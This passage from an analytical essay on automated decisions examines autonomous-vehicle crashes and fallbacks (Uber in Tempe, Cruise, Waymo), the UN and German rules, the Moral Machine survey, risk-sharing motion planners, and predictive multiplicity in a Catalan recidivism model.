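Uber's software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when 22 metres remained. It then held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. The car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during that second.

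Uber told the investigators that it added the delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, which could make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. Braking suddenly for no reason can itself cause a crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't record how many of those followed needless braking.

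The weight this worry deserves depends on how bad each of the two mistakes is, as it did for the bank. If a needless hard stop is a hundredth as bad as hitting a pedestrian, the car should brake whenever the probability of a real hazard is above about 1%. Uber's delay applied to every emergency, however likely the hazard was to be real.

The software's behaviour after the delay is harder to defend. If maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, and not to brake fully just to make the crash less severe. Worry about false alarms can't justify this, because the one-second check was over and the hazard was still there. By a rough calculation, if the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software registered the emergency, with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, it would have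 hit her at about 23 mph instead of 39, with about a third of the energy.

Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard in emergencies, but the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to decide what to do. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands.

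When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed action suppression, allowed hard braking even when a crash was unavoidable, and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. The software also retained an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version with these and other changes, and reported that the new version would have identified the pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. It also reported no increase in false alarms. But Uber had cut its maximum testing speed to 25 mph, where a car stops in about 9 metres and a needless stop is less dangerous. We don't know how the new software would have performed at 45 mph.

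### A pull-over that went wrong

By the time its software registered the danger, the car in Tempe could no longer stop without causing harm. A car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, could have stayed still without doing further harm after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver had hit a woman and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked, struck her and stopped. The car then began to pull over to get out of traffic, as its design required after some kinds of collision, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise said in a recall notice the following month that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact.

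Pulling over is usually sensible, because a car that stays in a traffic lane after a minor bump can cause a second crash and blocks everyone behind it. But whether pulling over is safe depends on what has just happened, so the fallback relied on another prediction, which was wrong. Engineers can't avoid uncertainty by adding a fallback for uncertain cases, because the software still has to identify when the fallback is safe.

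The Cruise car also no longer had to act at once. The software in Tempe had 1.2 seconds, but the Cruise car had already stopped, and waiting another minute would have allowed someone to look under it. Traffic would have backed up, but that is a small harm compared with moving a car that has a person beneath it. California later withdrew Cruise's permits for driverless passenger service and driverless testing, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

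A new UN standard for automated driving includes a rule for this situation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' lobby, quotes a draft in comments to the US government that would keep a vehicle stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent", such as a police officer, directs it to move. The Alliance objects that the rule depends on such people being close by, when emergency response times vary widely across the country. A car with a dented door in a dark freeway lane may well be safer moving to the shoulder than waiting 20 minutes for an officer. But moving a car with someone trapped under it is worse than keeping it still unnecessarily, so a reasonable rule might keep the car still until someone has checked that nobody is under or against it.

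### When every car needs help at once

In *remote assistance*, a person at a distant desk looks at pictures from the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a route while the software keeps driving. This differs from remote driving, in which the person steers. Remote assistance works only when the car can wait safely for an answer. It can't help in an emergency like the one in Tempe, because the crash would be over before anyone had looked at the screen.

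According to press reports in February 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at a time for some 3,000 vehicles. That is about one person for every 43 cars, which is enough if the cars rarely need help and need it at different times. But on 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused many of them to need help at once.

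The outage affected nearly a third of the city and put out traffic lights along major roads. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a human to confirm this. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the resulting delays added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups.

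Suppose that a blackout affects 500 cars, that each sends a request after every two minutes of driving, and that a person takes 30 seconds to answer. Seventy people working constantly can answer 140 requests a minute. Each car they release then drives for two minutes, so about 280 cars are moving at any time and the other 220 are standing in the road. If each car needed help only once in 20 minutes, the same staff would get about 25 requests a minute and hardly any car would wait. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company can't judge its staffing by an ordinary day, since a power cut puts all the cars in the same difficulty at once.

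As in the benefits office, each hand-over causes more delay when there is a backlog, so software should hand over less when many cars are in trouble. Waymo drew a similar conclusion. It had set up the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and it is now giving the cars information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". More human oversight had made conditions on the streets worse that day. The change is an improvement only if the software is right about dark junctions. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that it usually is, but Waymo doesn't say how many of them a person confirmed first.

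A stopped robotaxi mainly harms people outside it. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* recounts that San Francisco's emergency officials had grown angry as robotaxis repeatedly blocked their vehicles. Someone waiting for a blocked ambulance is also a decision subject, because the car's stop puts her at risk, but she cannot contact the company.

California's 2026 rules give emergency officials some control over this. Sierra Daily News reports that local officials can declare a temporary zone that automated vehicles must leave and may not enter, and that the rules set new standards for remote staff and require companies to report more data. Officials can electronically ask a company to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. If the rule had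 applied in December 2025, the city could have ordered the cars out of the worst streets instead of waiting for Waymo to act. But a car that is waiting for a remote answer, or is stuck behind others that are, may not be able to leave in two minutes, so an order to clear an area works best before a queue forms.

### What the UN rules mean by a safe stop

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes an approach built on a *safety case*, a documented argument by the manufacturer that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts depended more on this argument,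 on the manufacturer's safety management and on monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) records. (GlobalAutoRegs is a website that tracks vehicle regulation.)

The forum approved two texts, each under a different treaty. One, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July 2026 gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). The other is a technical standard that each country must write into its own law, though the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, notes that a country can decline if it explains why in writing.

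Both texts use the term *mitigated risk condition* for the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle must reach when it cannot continue. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a vehicle security company, explains that the rules distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over from systems that don't. If a system needs such a person, its software must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If the person doesn't respond, the software must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition by itself.

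The older term was *minimal risk condition*. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), from a European glossary, defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a post about how ambiguous the term was in the standard that engineers used. One of the last corrections to the UN texts replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* (2026) records. Whatever the drafters' motive, the new wording is more honest, because "mitigated" implies only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been, while "minimal" suggests that no available state is safer. A car parked across a tram line, for example, might be in a mitigated risk condition.

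The rules require a mitigated risk condition in certain situations but don't specify how the vehicle gets there or where it ends up. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for a complete stop with the parking brake on. Its examples are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking space. Some of these are much more dangerous than others. The right stop depends on the fault and the road, so the drafters had reason to leave the choice open, but this also lets manufacturers decide how much risk to place on other people.

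Regulators may not find out how well these vehicles decide. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineers' association that wrote the older standard, points out a gap in the April draft. The draft required manufacturers to report when a vehicle failed to reach a mitigated risk condition it needed. That requirement did not cover a vehicle that reached one in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. An injury like the one in the Cruise case should still be reportable as a collision, but a robotaxi that stopped in front of a fire station would count as having successfully reached the condition.

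The UN rules also bar automated vehicles from disrupting traffic unreasonably and require them to respond to instructions from police and other road safety agents. Manufacturers may use remote staff to handle those instructions. But the working group said the first version does not cover remote assistance, so the rules don't specify how many cars one person may look after or how long a car may wait for an answer, which were the weak points in San Francisco.

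The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' lobby, also objects to a provision that an automated system's driving "shall not cause collisions". It argues that no driver could meet this standard, given blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping distances and reaction times, and it would prefer a ban on unreasonable risk. Some crashes are indeed unavoidable at any sensible speed, for example when a child runs out from behind a van five metres ahead. But stopping distance depends on the car's speed, which the software controls. If a car comes round a bend too fast to stop within the stretch of road its sensors cover, the manufacturer can't blame the collision on physics.

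### Why California closed its freeways to Waymo

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. It is hard for a car to pause safely there, because a stopped car in a freeway lane is a hazard, and a Waymo engineer whom Baron quotes noted that higher speeds make collisions more severe. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

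The department said it imposed the ban because Waymo's cars kept driving into active construction zones with workers and equipment in them, which it called an "imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, quotes the statement for the Associated Press and describes the two incidents that led to the ban. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were driving ahead of traffic to slow it down. Video of the second incident shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

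Waymo had already tried to fix its problems with construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company paused freeway service in May, partly because of earlier construction-zone incidents, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. The June recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. Waymo says the latest construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it has also suspended freeway rides in other states. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults, including that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely.

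So the ban is about recognising closed lanes and police vehicles and responding to them properly. The department did not object to how Waymo's cars stop when they cannot continue. The two issues are indirectly connected, because a fallback begins only when the software, or somebody watching, detects that something is wrong. Whatever fallback the three cars had did not keep them out of the construction zone. If the software did not detect a reason to stop, no rule about where to stop would have helped.

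Slowing down would have been a good response in both incidents. During a traffic break, every driver behind the patrol cars is slowing too, so braking is much less dangerous than it usually is on a freeway. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), thinks automated vehicles can make sophisticated judgements about the road but often "can't understand context". A human driver who has never seen a traffic break can guess what several police cars weaving across the lanes are trying to do.

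Three Waymo cars made the same mistake at the same site on the same day. Human drivers also follow one another into closed lanes, but they don't all run the same software. An error in Waymo's software can recur wherever its cars meet the same layout of cones, until the company fixes it. A correction also reaches the whole fleet, but the July return to freeways shows that a company can believe it has fixed a fault when it hasn't.

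### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

These cases don't show how often automated cars crash compared with human drivers, and the most striking figures on that come from Waymo itself. When it opened its freeway service in November 2025, Waymo claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*. By November 2026, Potter reports, it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

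The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because the company put more cars on the road. The falling rate is independent evidence that the cars are getting safer, but it compares Waymo only with its own past. For comparisons with human drivers, the public mostly depends on Waymo, whose business those comparisons support. Riggs, who doesn't work for Waymo, agrees that the data show automated vehicles are safer. Regulators should still want someone other than Waymo to check which human drivers it compares its cars with, and whether crashes are counted the same way for both.

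That choice matters because the UN draft would require driving at least as good as that of "a competent and careful human driver". Ordinary crash statistics include drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, so a car could be much safer than average and still less safe than a careful driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that nobody has defined the careful driver in measurable terms. The complaint is fair, but a 95% reduction, if it holds up, is large enough that the car could match even a driver who is much safer than average.

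Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo's cars and average American traffic. Waymo had driven more than 100 million autonomous miles by December 2025. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had about one death in that distance and could easily have had none. Most of Waymo's miles were presumably on city streets, so its record is a poor guide to safety on freeways.

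Crash rates also leave out some of the harm described here, such as when a robotaxi blocks a junction for ten minutes in a blackout or drives through a construction zone without hitting anybody. But pedestrians and cyclists, who bear most of the risk on city streets, would have good reason to want these cars there even if the true reduction in injuries were half what Waymo claims. California's order allows for this by letting Waymo's cars keep carrying passengers on surface streets, while requiring the company to show that they can recognise a closed lane before they return to freeways.

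## Choosing whom to put at risk in an unavoidable crash

A driver with half a second before a crash brakes or swerves by reflex. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate* points out that a human driver usually gets the benefit of the doubt, whereas an automated vehicle's code can fix the outcome in advance. The engineers who write that code have months to think and are in no danger. Their choice also applies to every car that runs the software, so the same kind of person, such as a pedestrian or a passenger, could be put at risk each time the situation recurs.

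The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) illustrates the difference between a driver's decision and a programmed one with a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead. A human driver could drive off the cliff and die, or stay on the road and risk killing the children. If she drives off the cliff, she sacrifices herself, but if an engineer programmed the car to do it, someone else has sacrificed her. The commission worries that she would then lose her say over her own death, even if the engineer's choice was right.

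A planned response is harder to forgive than a reflex, but it may well be better for the people on the road, since engineers can compare options that a frightened driver would never consider. Engineers also can't avoid choosing how the car will respond. Uber, for example, designed the Tempe car not to brake fully in crashes it could no longer prevent.

### The Moral Machine

One way to choose is to ask the public. In June 2016, researchers opened a website, the Moral Machine, where visitors saw a driverless car about to crash and chose what it should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 2.3 million people took part and that the site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

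Each dilemma had two possible outcomes. In one example, the car's brakes have failed. If it holds its course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it.

Visitors judged 13 dilemmas in a session. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: men or women, young or old, fit or unfit, high or low social status, humans or pets, and more or fewer lives. The website also randomly varied whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car stayed on course. This variation let the researchers estimate how much each detail affected visitors' choices on its own.

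Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old, so visitors chose the younger group about three times in four. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the weaker preferences from strongest to weakest: sparing those who obeyed the law, those of high status, those of a healthy weight, women, and pedestrians, and finally having the car hold its course.

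The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The "Western" cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the "Eastern" one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" one consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, where people also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and respondents in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.

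These respondents found the website themselves and were not selected to represent their countries. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what societies want. The researchers are somewhat reassured that the clusters resemble those in earlier research on culture, which is evidence that visitors weren't clicking at random. But people who are seldom online still had little influence on the results.

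### Why popular preferences make poor rules

Awad and colleagues argue that the results are worth collecting because if people reject the ethics of driverless cars, they won't use the cars and will lose whatever safety the cars would have brought. They don't propose turning the results directly into rules.

Satisfying people in this way may be impossible. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) recounts an earlier finding by the same research group that people want other people's cars to minimise total harm but want their own car to protect whoever is inside it. They could therefore approve of a harm-minimising rule for everyone and still be reluctant to buy a car that follows it.

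Visitors also expressed some preferences that no decent regulator would adopt, such as sparing executives more often than homeless people. A regulator who rejects that preference but keeps the one for saving more lives needs a principle other than popularity to justify the choice, because both preferences were popular. We should be debating that principle instead of the survey.

Age is a harder case. Many people who would never rank lives by income think that a child has more to lose than an 80-year-old. But the form of the question may have exaggerated how much they want cars to act on this. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, report several studies with a revised design and conclude that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the forced choice between two outcomes. In the original design, a visitor who thought that cars should ignore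 age could not give that answer. A visitor who used age only to break a tie was still counted as preferring to save the young, though she might be appalled by a car that estimated people's ages to decide whom to hit.

The philosopher John Harris, one of the critics Nyholm discusses, objects to the whole method of collecting people's gut reactions to cartoon scenarios. He thinks societies should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation.

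Another problem is that preferences differ between countries, so if manufacturers followed local preferences, a car could change whom it spares when it crosses a border. *The Relativistic Car* explains that a moral relativist can accept this, because on that view an act can be right for members of one culture and wrong for members of another. A universalist has to conclude that one of the two countries is mistaken.

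Regulators can still use surveys to learn which rules they will have to defend. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child under a rule that gives children no special status. According to *Goodness behind a wheel*, some researchers want to combine the public's intuitions with expert judgement. That seems sensible if the experts must give reasons when they overrule the public.

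### Germany's rules of 2017

The German commission rejected any preference for the young a year before the Moral Machine results appeared. Its 14 members, who included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, agreed on 20 rules. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

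Rule 8 concerns true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. The commission holds that nobody can standardise the answers or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others has acted unlawfully, but a court may find her not culpable. The court judges this afterwards, from the details of the case, and the commission doubts that engineers could turn such judgements into general instructions beforehand.

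Rule 9's ban on using personal features is compatible with reducing injuries as long as the software only counts people. Software that also estimates how badly each person would be hurt could save more lives by taking age into account, because a frail 80-year-old is more likely to die in a collision than a healthy 30-year-old. The rule forbids this, so to avoid ranking people by their bodies, the commission accepts that a few more people may die.

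Reducing injuries is harder to reconcile with the ban on offsetting victims. The commission argues that programming to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduces the risk to every road user equally. It compares this with vaccination, which is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will suffer a rare side effect.

Suppose a car with failed brakes is heading for five people and could swerve to hit one other person instead. If all six were equally likely to be the one standing alone, a rule to swerve would cut each person's chance of being killed from five in six to one in six, so it meets the commission's condition. But a car that follows the rule kills one person to save five, and the commission insists that lives must not be offset against each other even in an emergency.

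The provisions are consistent on a narrower reading. Engineers may reduce injuries by making the car brake earlier or, when everyone at risk is already in danger, take the least harmful path, but they may not make it steer at someone who was safe. This reading also fits the last sentence of rule 9, which says that people involved in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved. The commission came close to this position. It thought it reasonable to save as many people as possible when several are already in imminent danger, but its members could not fully agree and called for more research.

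Rule 8 makes more sense as a warning that every answer to a dilemma will be open to criticism than as a ban on having one. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, summarized its view for the public in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, saying that it is not up to programmers to choose who survives a crash. But a car has to do something in a dilemma, and if every car brakes in its lane, programmers have chosen that as the standard answer.

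### Are these dilemmas too unrealistic to matter?

The debate about such crashes draws heavily on the *trolley problem*, a set of thought experiments in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one. In 2016, Nyholm and his colleague Jilles Smids argued that the comparison is misleading because in a trolley case we know exactly who will die under each option, whereas a car's software has only estimates. The software in Tempe, for example, could not determine whether it had detected a vehicle or a bicycle. The Moral Machine's dilemmas also leave out this uncertainty by giving every character's age and fate as known, which Awad and colleagues concede is technologically unrealistic.

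Nyholm and Smids also objected that trolley cases leave out responsibility. Nyholm notes that other philosophers have since developed the related point that people in trolley cases are usually equally innocent, whereas in real traffic one person's recklessness often causes the danger, and it may be fairer for that person to bear more of the risk. This is plausible, but a car would have to judge fault in about a second, without a hearing or appeal.

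Others doubt that the dilemmas will arise at all. Johannes Himmelreich, whose argument Nyholm summarises, thinks that a car travelling too fast to avoid a crash will also be travelling too fast to make a meaningful choice. Rebecca Davnall argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that the best response is always the car's best emergency stop. Physics largely supports her, because tyres have limited grip and any grip used to turn is unavailable for braking, so a car that swerves usually crashes at a higher speed than one that only brakes.

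Her argument assumes working brakes, which the car in the Moral Machine example lacks but nearly every car on the road has. The public may agree with her. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this produced the best outcome.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling replies that trolley cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics, and can clarify our priorities even if they never happen. An engineer wouldn't design a boiler from the ideal gas law alone, though. Similarly, Keeling's argument is a good reason to discuss trolley cases in a seminar, but it isn't enough to justify programming the answers into cars.

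A better reply is that a car divides risk between people whenever it chooses a speed, a gap or a position in its lane, not only in rare emergencies. The IEAI, an institute for AI ethics in Munich, says this applies even to routine decisions about braking and distance. Himmelreich agrees that the hard questions come from everyday situations and calls the extreme ones a distraction. Each everyday decision shifts only a tiny amount of risk, but a fleet of cars makes a great many of them.

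### Thirty centimetres

Suppose a car is passing between a lorry in the next lane and a cyclist near the kerb. It can stay in the middle of its lane, with or without slowing down, or move 30 cm away from the lorry and closer to the cyclist.

All the figures in this table are invented. The first number in each product is how many crashes would happen in 100 million such passes. The second is how badly the crash would hurt that person, on a scale from 0 (unhurt) to 100 (killed). The lorry driver sits high in his cab, so we can assume he is safe.

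| | Car's occupant | Cyclist | Total harm | Harm to the worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 10 × 30 = 300 | 4 × 80 = 320 | 620 | 320 |
| 30 cm closer to the cyclist | 4 × 30 = 120 | 5 × 80 = 400 | 520 | 400 |
| Middle of the lane, but slower | 5 × 30 = 150 | 2 × 80 = 160 | 310 | 160 |

If we set aside slowing down for now, minimising total harm means moving the car closer to the cyclist, because this reduces the total from 620 to 520. Protecting the worst-off person means keeping the car where it is, because moving raises the cyclist's expected harm from 320 to 400.

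The argument for moving is that the occupant gains 180 while the cyclist loses only 80. Staying in the middle is better only if harm to the cyclist counts at least 2.25 times as much as the same harm to the occupant. The argument for staying is that the cyclist is already in more danger, does not benefit from the car's journey and has not agreed to the extra risk.

The number of passengers affects these two aims differently. If a bus carried 40 people, each facing the same risk as the car's occupant, moving would lower their combined risk by 7,200 and raise the cyclist's by 80. The rule of protecting the worst-off person would still forbid it, which is hard to defend. If the car is empty, both rules favour staying in the middle, so an empty robotaxi should give cyclists more room than a full one.

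Moving closer to the cyclist also fails the German commission's test, because it doesn't reduce the risk to every road user. Some cyclists never ride in robotaxis, so they would face the added risk without getting the benefit. If everybody spent as much time cycling past robotaxis as riding in them, moving closer would reduce each person's average expected harm from 310 to 260, and they could all reasonably agree to it.

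Slowing down passes the test because it halves the expected harm to both people, but it takes longer. If it adds ten seconds to each pass, 100 million passes delay the occupants by about 32 years in total, not counting anyone stuck behind them. Over those passes, slowing down prevents harm equivalent to about three deaths, compared with driving down the middle at full speed. Most people would probably accept that trade, but they wouldn't accept unlimited delays for safety, since otherwise cars would never exceed walking pace.

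A manufacturer would struggle to check figures like these against real crashes, because the first two positions differ by one cyclist crash in 100 million passes. It would have to rely on a model of how crashes happen, and if the model underestimated the danger to cyclists, the cars would regularly pass too close to them.

### Software that shares out risk

Researchers have begun to build such comparisons into *motion planners*, the software that chooses a vehicle's path and speed. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that combines five principles: minimise total risk, give priority to the worst-off, treat people equally, take account of responsibility, and keep risk below an acceptable maximum. According to the IEAI, this planner put cyclists at less risk than a selfish planner did in the researchers'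 simulations.

As the lane example shows, these principles can lead to opposite actions, so somebody has to decide how much weight each one gets. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a planner that learns to reduce both the average risk and large differences in risk between people. Penalizing only the differences would be dangerous, because the car in the lane example could eliminate the difference between 300 and 320 by making its occupant less safe, which would help nobody.

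Equal treatment is ambiguous too. In interviews for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert wanted pedestrians and vehicle occupants to receive the same consideration, and several stressed protecting vulnerable people. The car moves towards the cyclist if the same consideration means giving equal weight to equal harm, but stays where it is if vulnerable people come first.

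Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, tested how much a car could help others by accepting more risk itself. They estimated risk separately for each road user, because the same collision can harm one person far more than another and a driver may be unable to predict a car in her blind spot. They compared three planners in 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, merging lanes and on a US highway. One counted only the risk to its own car, another only the risk to others, and the third counted both.

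Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner, which counted risk both to its own car and to others, raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. At one T-junction, the selfish planner turned left in front of an approaching vehicle, while the other two waited for it to pass. The purely altruistic planner produced the most total risk. Compared with the combined planner, it put its own car in much more danger without making other people consistently much safer.

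These percentages come from the planners' own model of risk, not from injury data. The other vehicles followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, and the researchers set by hand how well other road users could predict the car's movements. The results still suggest that a planner that ignores other people can put them at considerable extra risk for a fairly small gain in its own car's safety.

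The combined planner also has a moral view built into it. Its formula for risk is proportional to the sum of everyone's risk, so on the invented figures above it would move closer to the cyclist unless that reduced travel efficiency too much, whereas a planner designed to protect the worst-off person would not move closer. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that striking this balance is currently left mainly to the vehicle's designer. The German commission wanted guidance on programming such vehicles to be public and reviewed by an independent body. If a manufacturer had to publish how it weighs a cyclist's injury against a passenger's, it would have to defend that weighting to cyclists as well as to its customers.

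## Near-tied scores and equally accurate models that disagree

A place on a course, a job or a hospital bed goes to one person. Suppose a college ranks applicants by their estimated probability of finishing a course and has one place left. The next two applicants score 0.612 and 0.609, so the college admits the first and rejects the second.

People often confuse three problems. A model's prediction about one person may be uncertain, such as a 50% chance of finishing. Two people may be in a *near tie*, meaning their scores differ by less than the model's error. Equally accurate models may also give the same person different outcomes, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*.

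Each problem can occur without the others. Two applicants who score 0.972 and 0.969 will both very probably finish, but they are nearly tied if they compete for one place. Software that hands over low-confidence cases would not flag them. In Tempe, the car's software had low confidence about a single object, whose label kept changing, but it did not have to rank that object against others.

### What a gap of 0.003 is worth

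The two scores are estimates, and they would come out slightly differently if the college trained its model on another sample of past students. The *standard error of the difference* measures how much the gap between them would typically vary from sample to sample. Suppose it is 0.03, ten times the gap. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the college knows nothing else about the two applicants, the probability that the lower scorer really has the better chance of finishing is

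Φ(−0.003 / 0.03) = Φ(−0.1) ≈ 0.46,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. So the model has the two applicants in the wrong order with a probability of about 46%. The gap would have to be about 0.049 to bring that probability down to 5%.

When comparing two applicants, the error that matters is the one in the gap between their scores, which can be smaller or larger than the error in each score. If both scores are off by the same amount in the same direction, the applicants' order doesn't change. If the two errors are unrelated, a standard error of about 0.02 in each score gives a standard error of about 0.03 in the gap.

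The college gains very little by following the ranking. Over 1,000 decisions like this one, it can expect 1.5 more students to finish than if it tossed a coin each time. If it could find out which applicant really had the better chance of finishing, it could expect about 10 more on top of that. The applicants have much more at stake, because only one of them gets the place.

### How researchers measure disagreement between models

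The college could also have ended up with a different model. Engineers choose which features to include and which records to train on, and many training methods start from random numbers. Different choices often produce models that are about equally accurate. A *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

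One way to measure predictive multiplicity is to draw two models at random from the set and see how often they give a person the same outcome. Suppose seven of ten models would admit an applicant and three would reject her. Ten models form 45 pairs. Both models would admit her in 21 pairs and reject her in 3, so they agree in 24 of the 45 pairs, or 53%. Averaging this percentage over all applicants gives the rate of agreement for the whole set of models.

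A stricter measure counts everyone whose outcome changes under at least one of the models. If nine of the ten would admit her, the rate of agreement is 80%, but the stricter measure still counts her as someone whose place depends on the choice of model.

Equally accurate models may always agree, or they may disagree often. Suppose two models make yes-or-no decisions about the same people, and each gets 20% of them wrong. The models disagree only when one is wrong and the other is right, so they always agree if they make the same mistakes, and disagree on 40% of the people if their mistakes never overlap.

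### Seventy-eight models for one prison system

Prisons in Catalonia have used a program called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Staff consider its risk levels when they prepare evaluations for decisions about parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records of 17,542 releases to find out how much the prediction for a prisoner depends on the choice of scoring formula. They built 78 formulas that were about equally accurate and had similar gaps in error rates between groups, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

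Two formulas picked at random made the same prediction about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. For the other roughly 560 people, the prediction depended on which formula the prison used. Most of these people had scores close to the threshold.

Singh and Castillo proved a lower limit on the average agreement of any set of models with a given average error rate. By that limit, 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of the time, as the study's basic models were on the 2019 releases, might agree only 54% of the time. The actual models agreed much more often because they mostly made the same mistakes, even though the weights they gave to the same facts varied a great deal.

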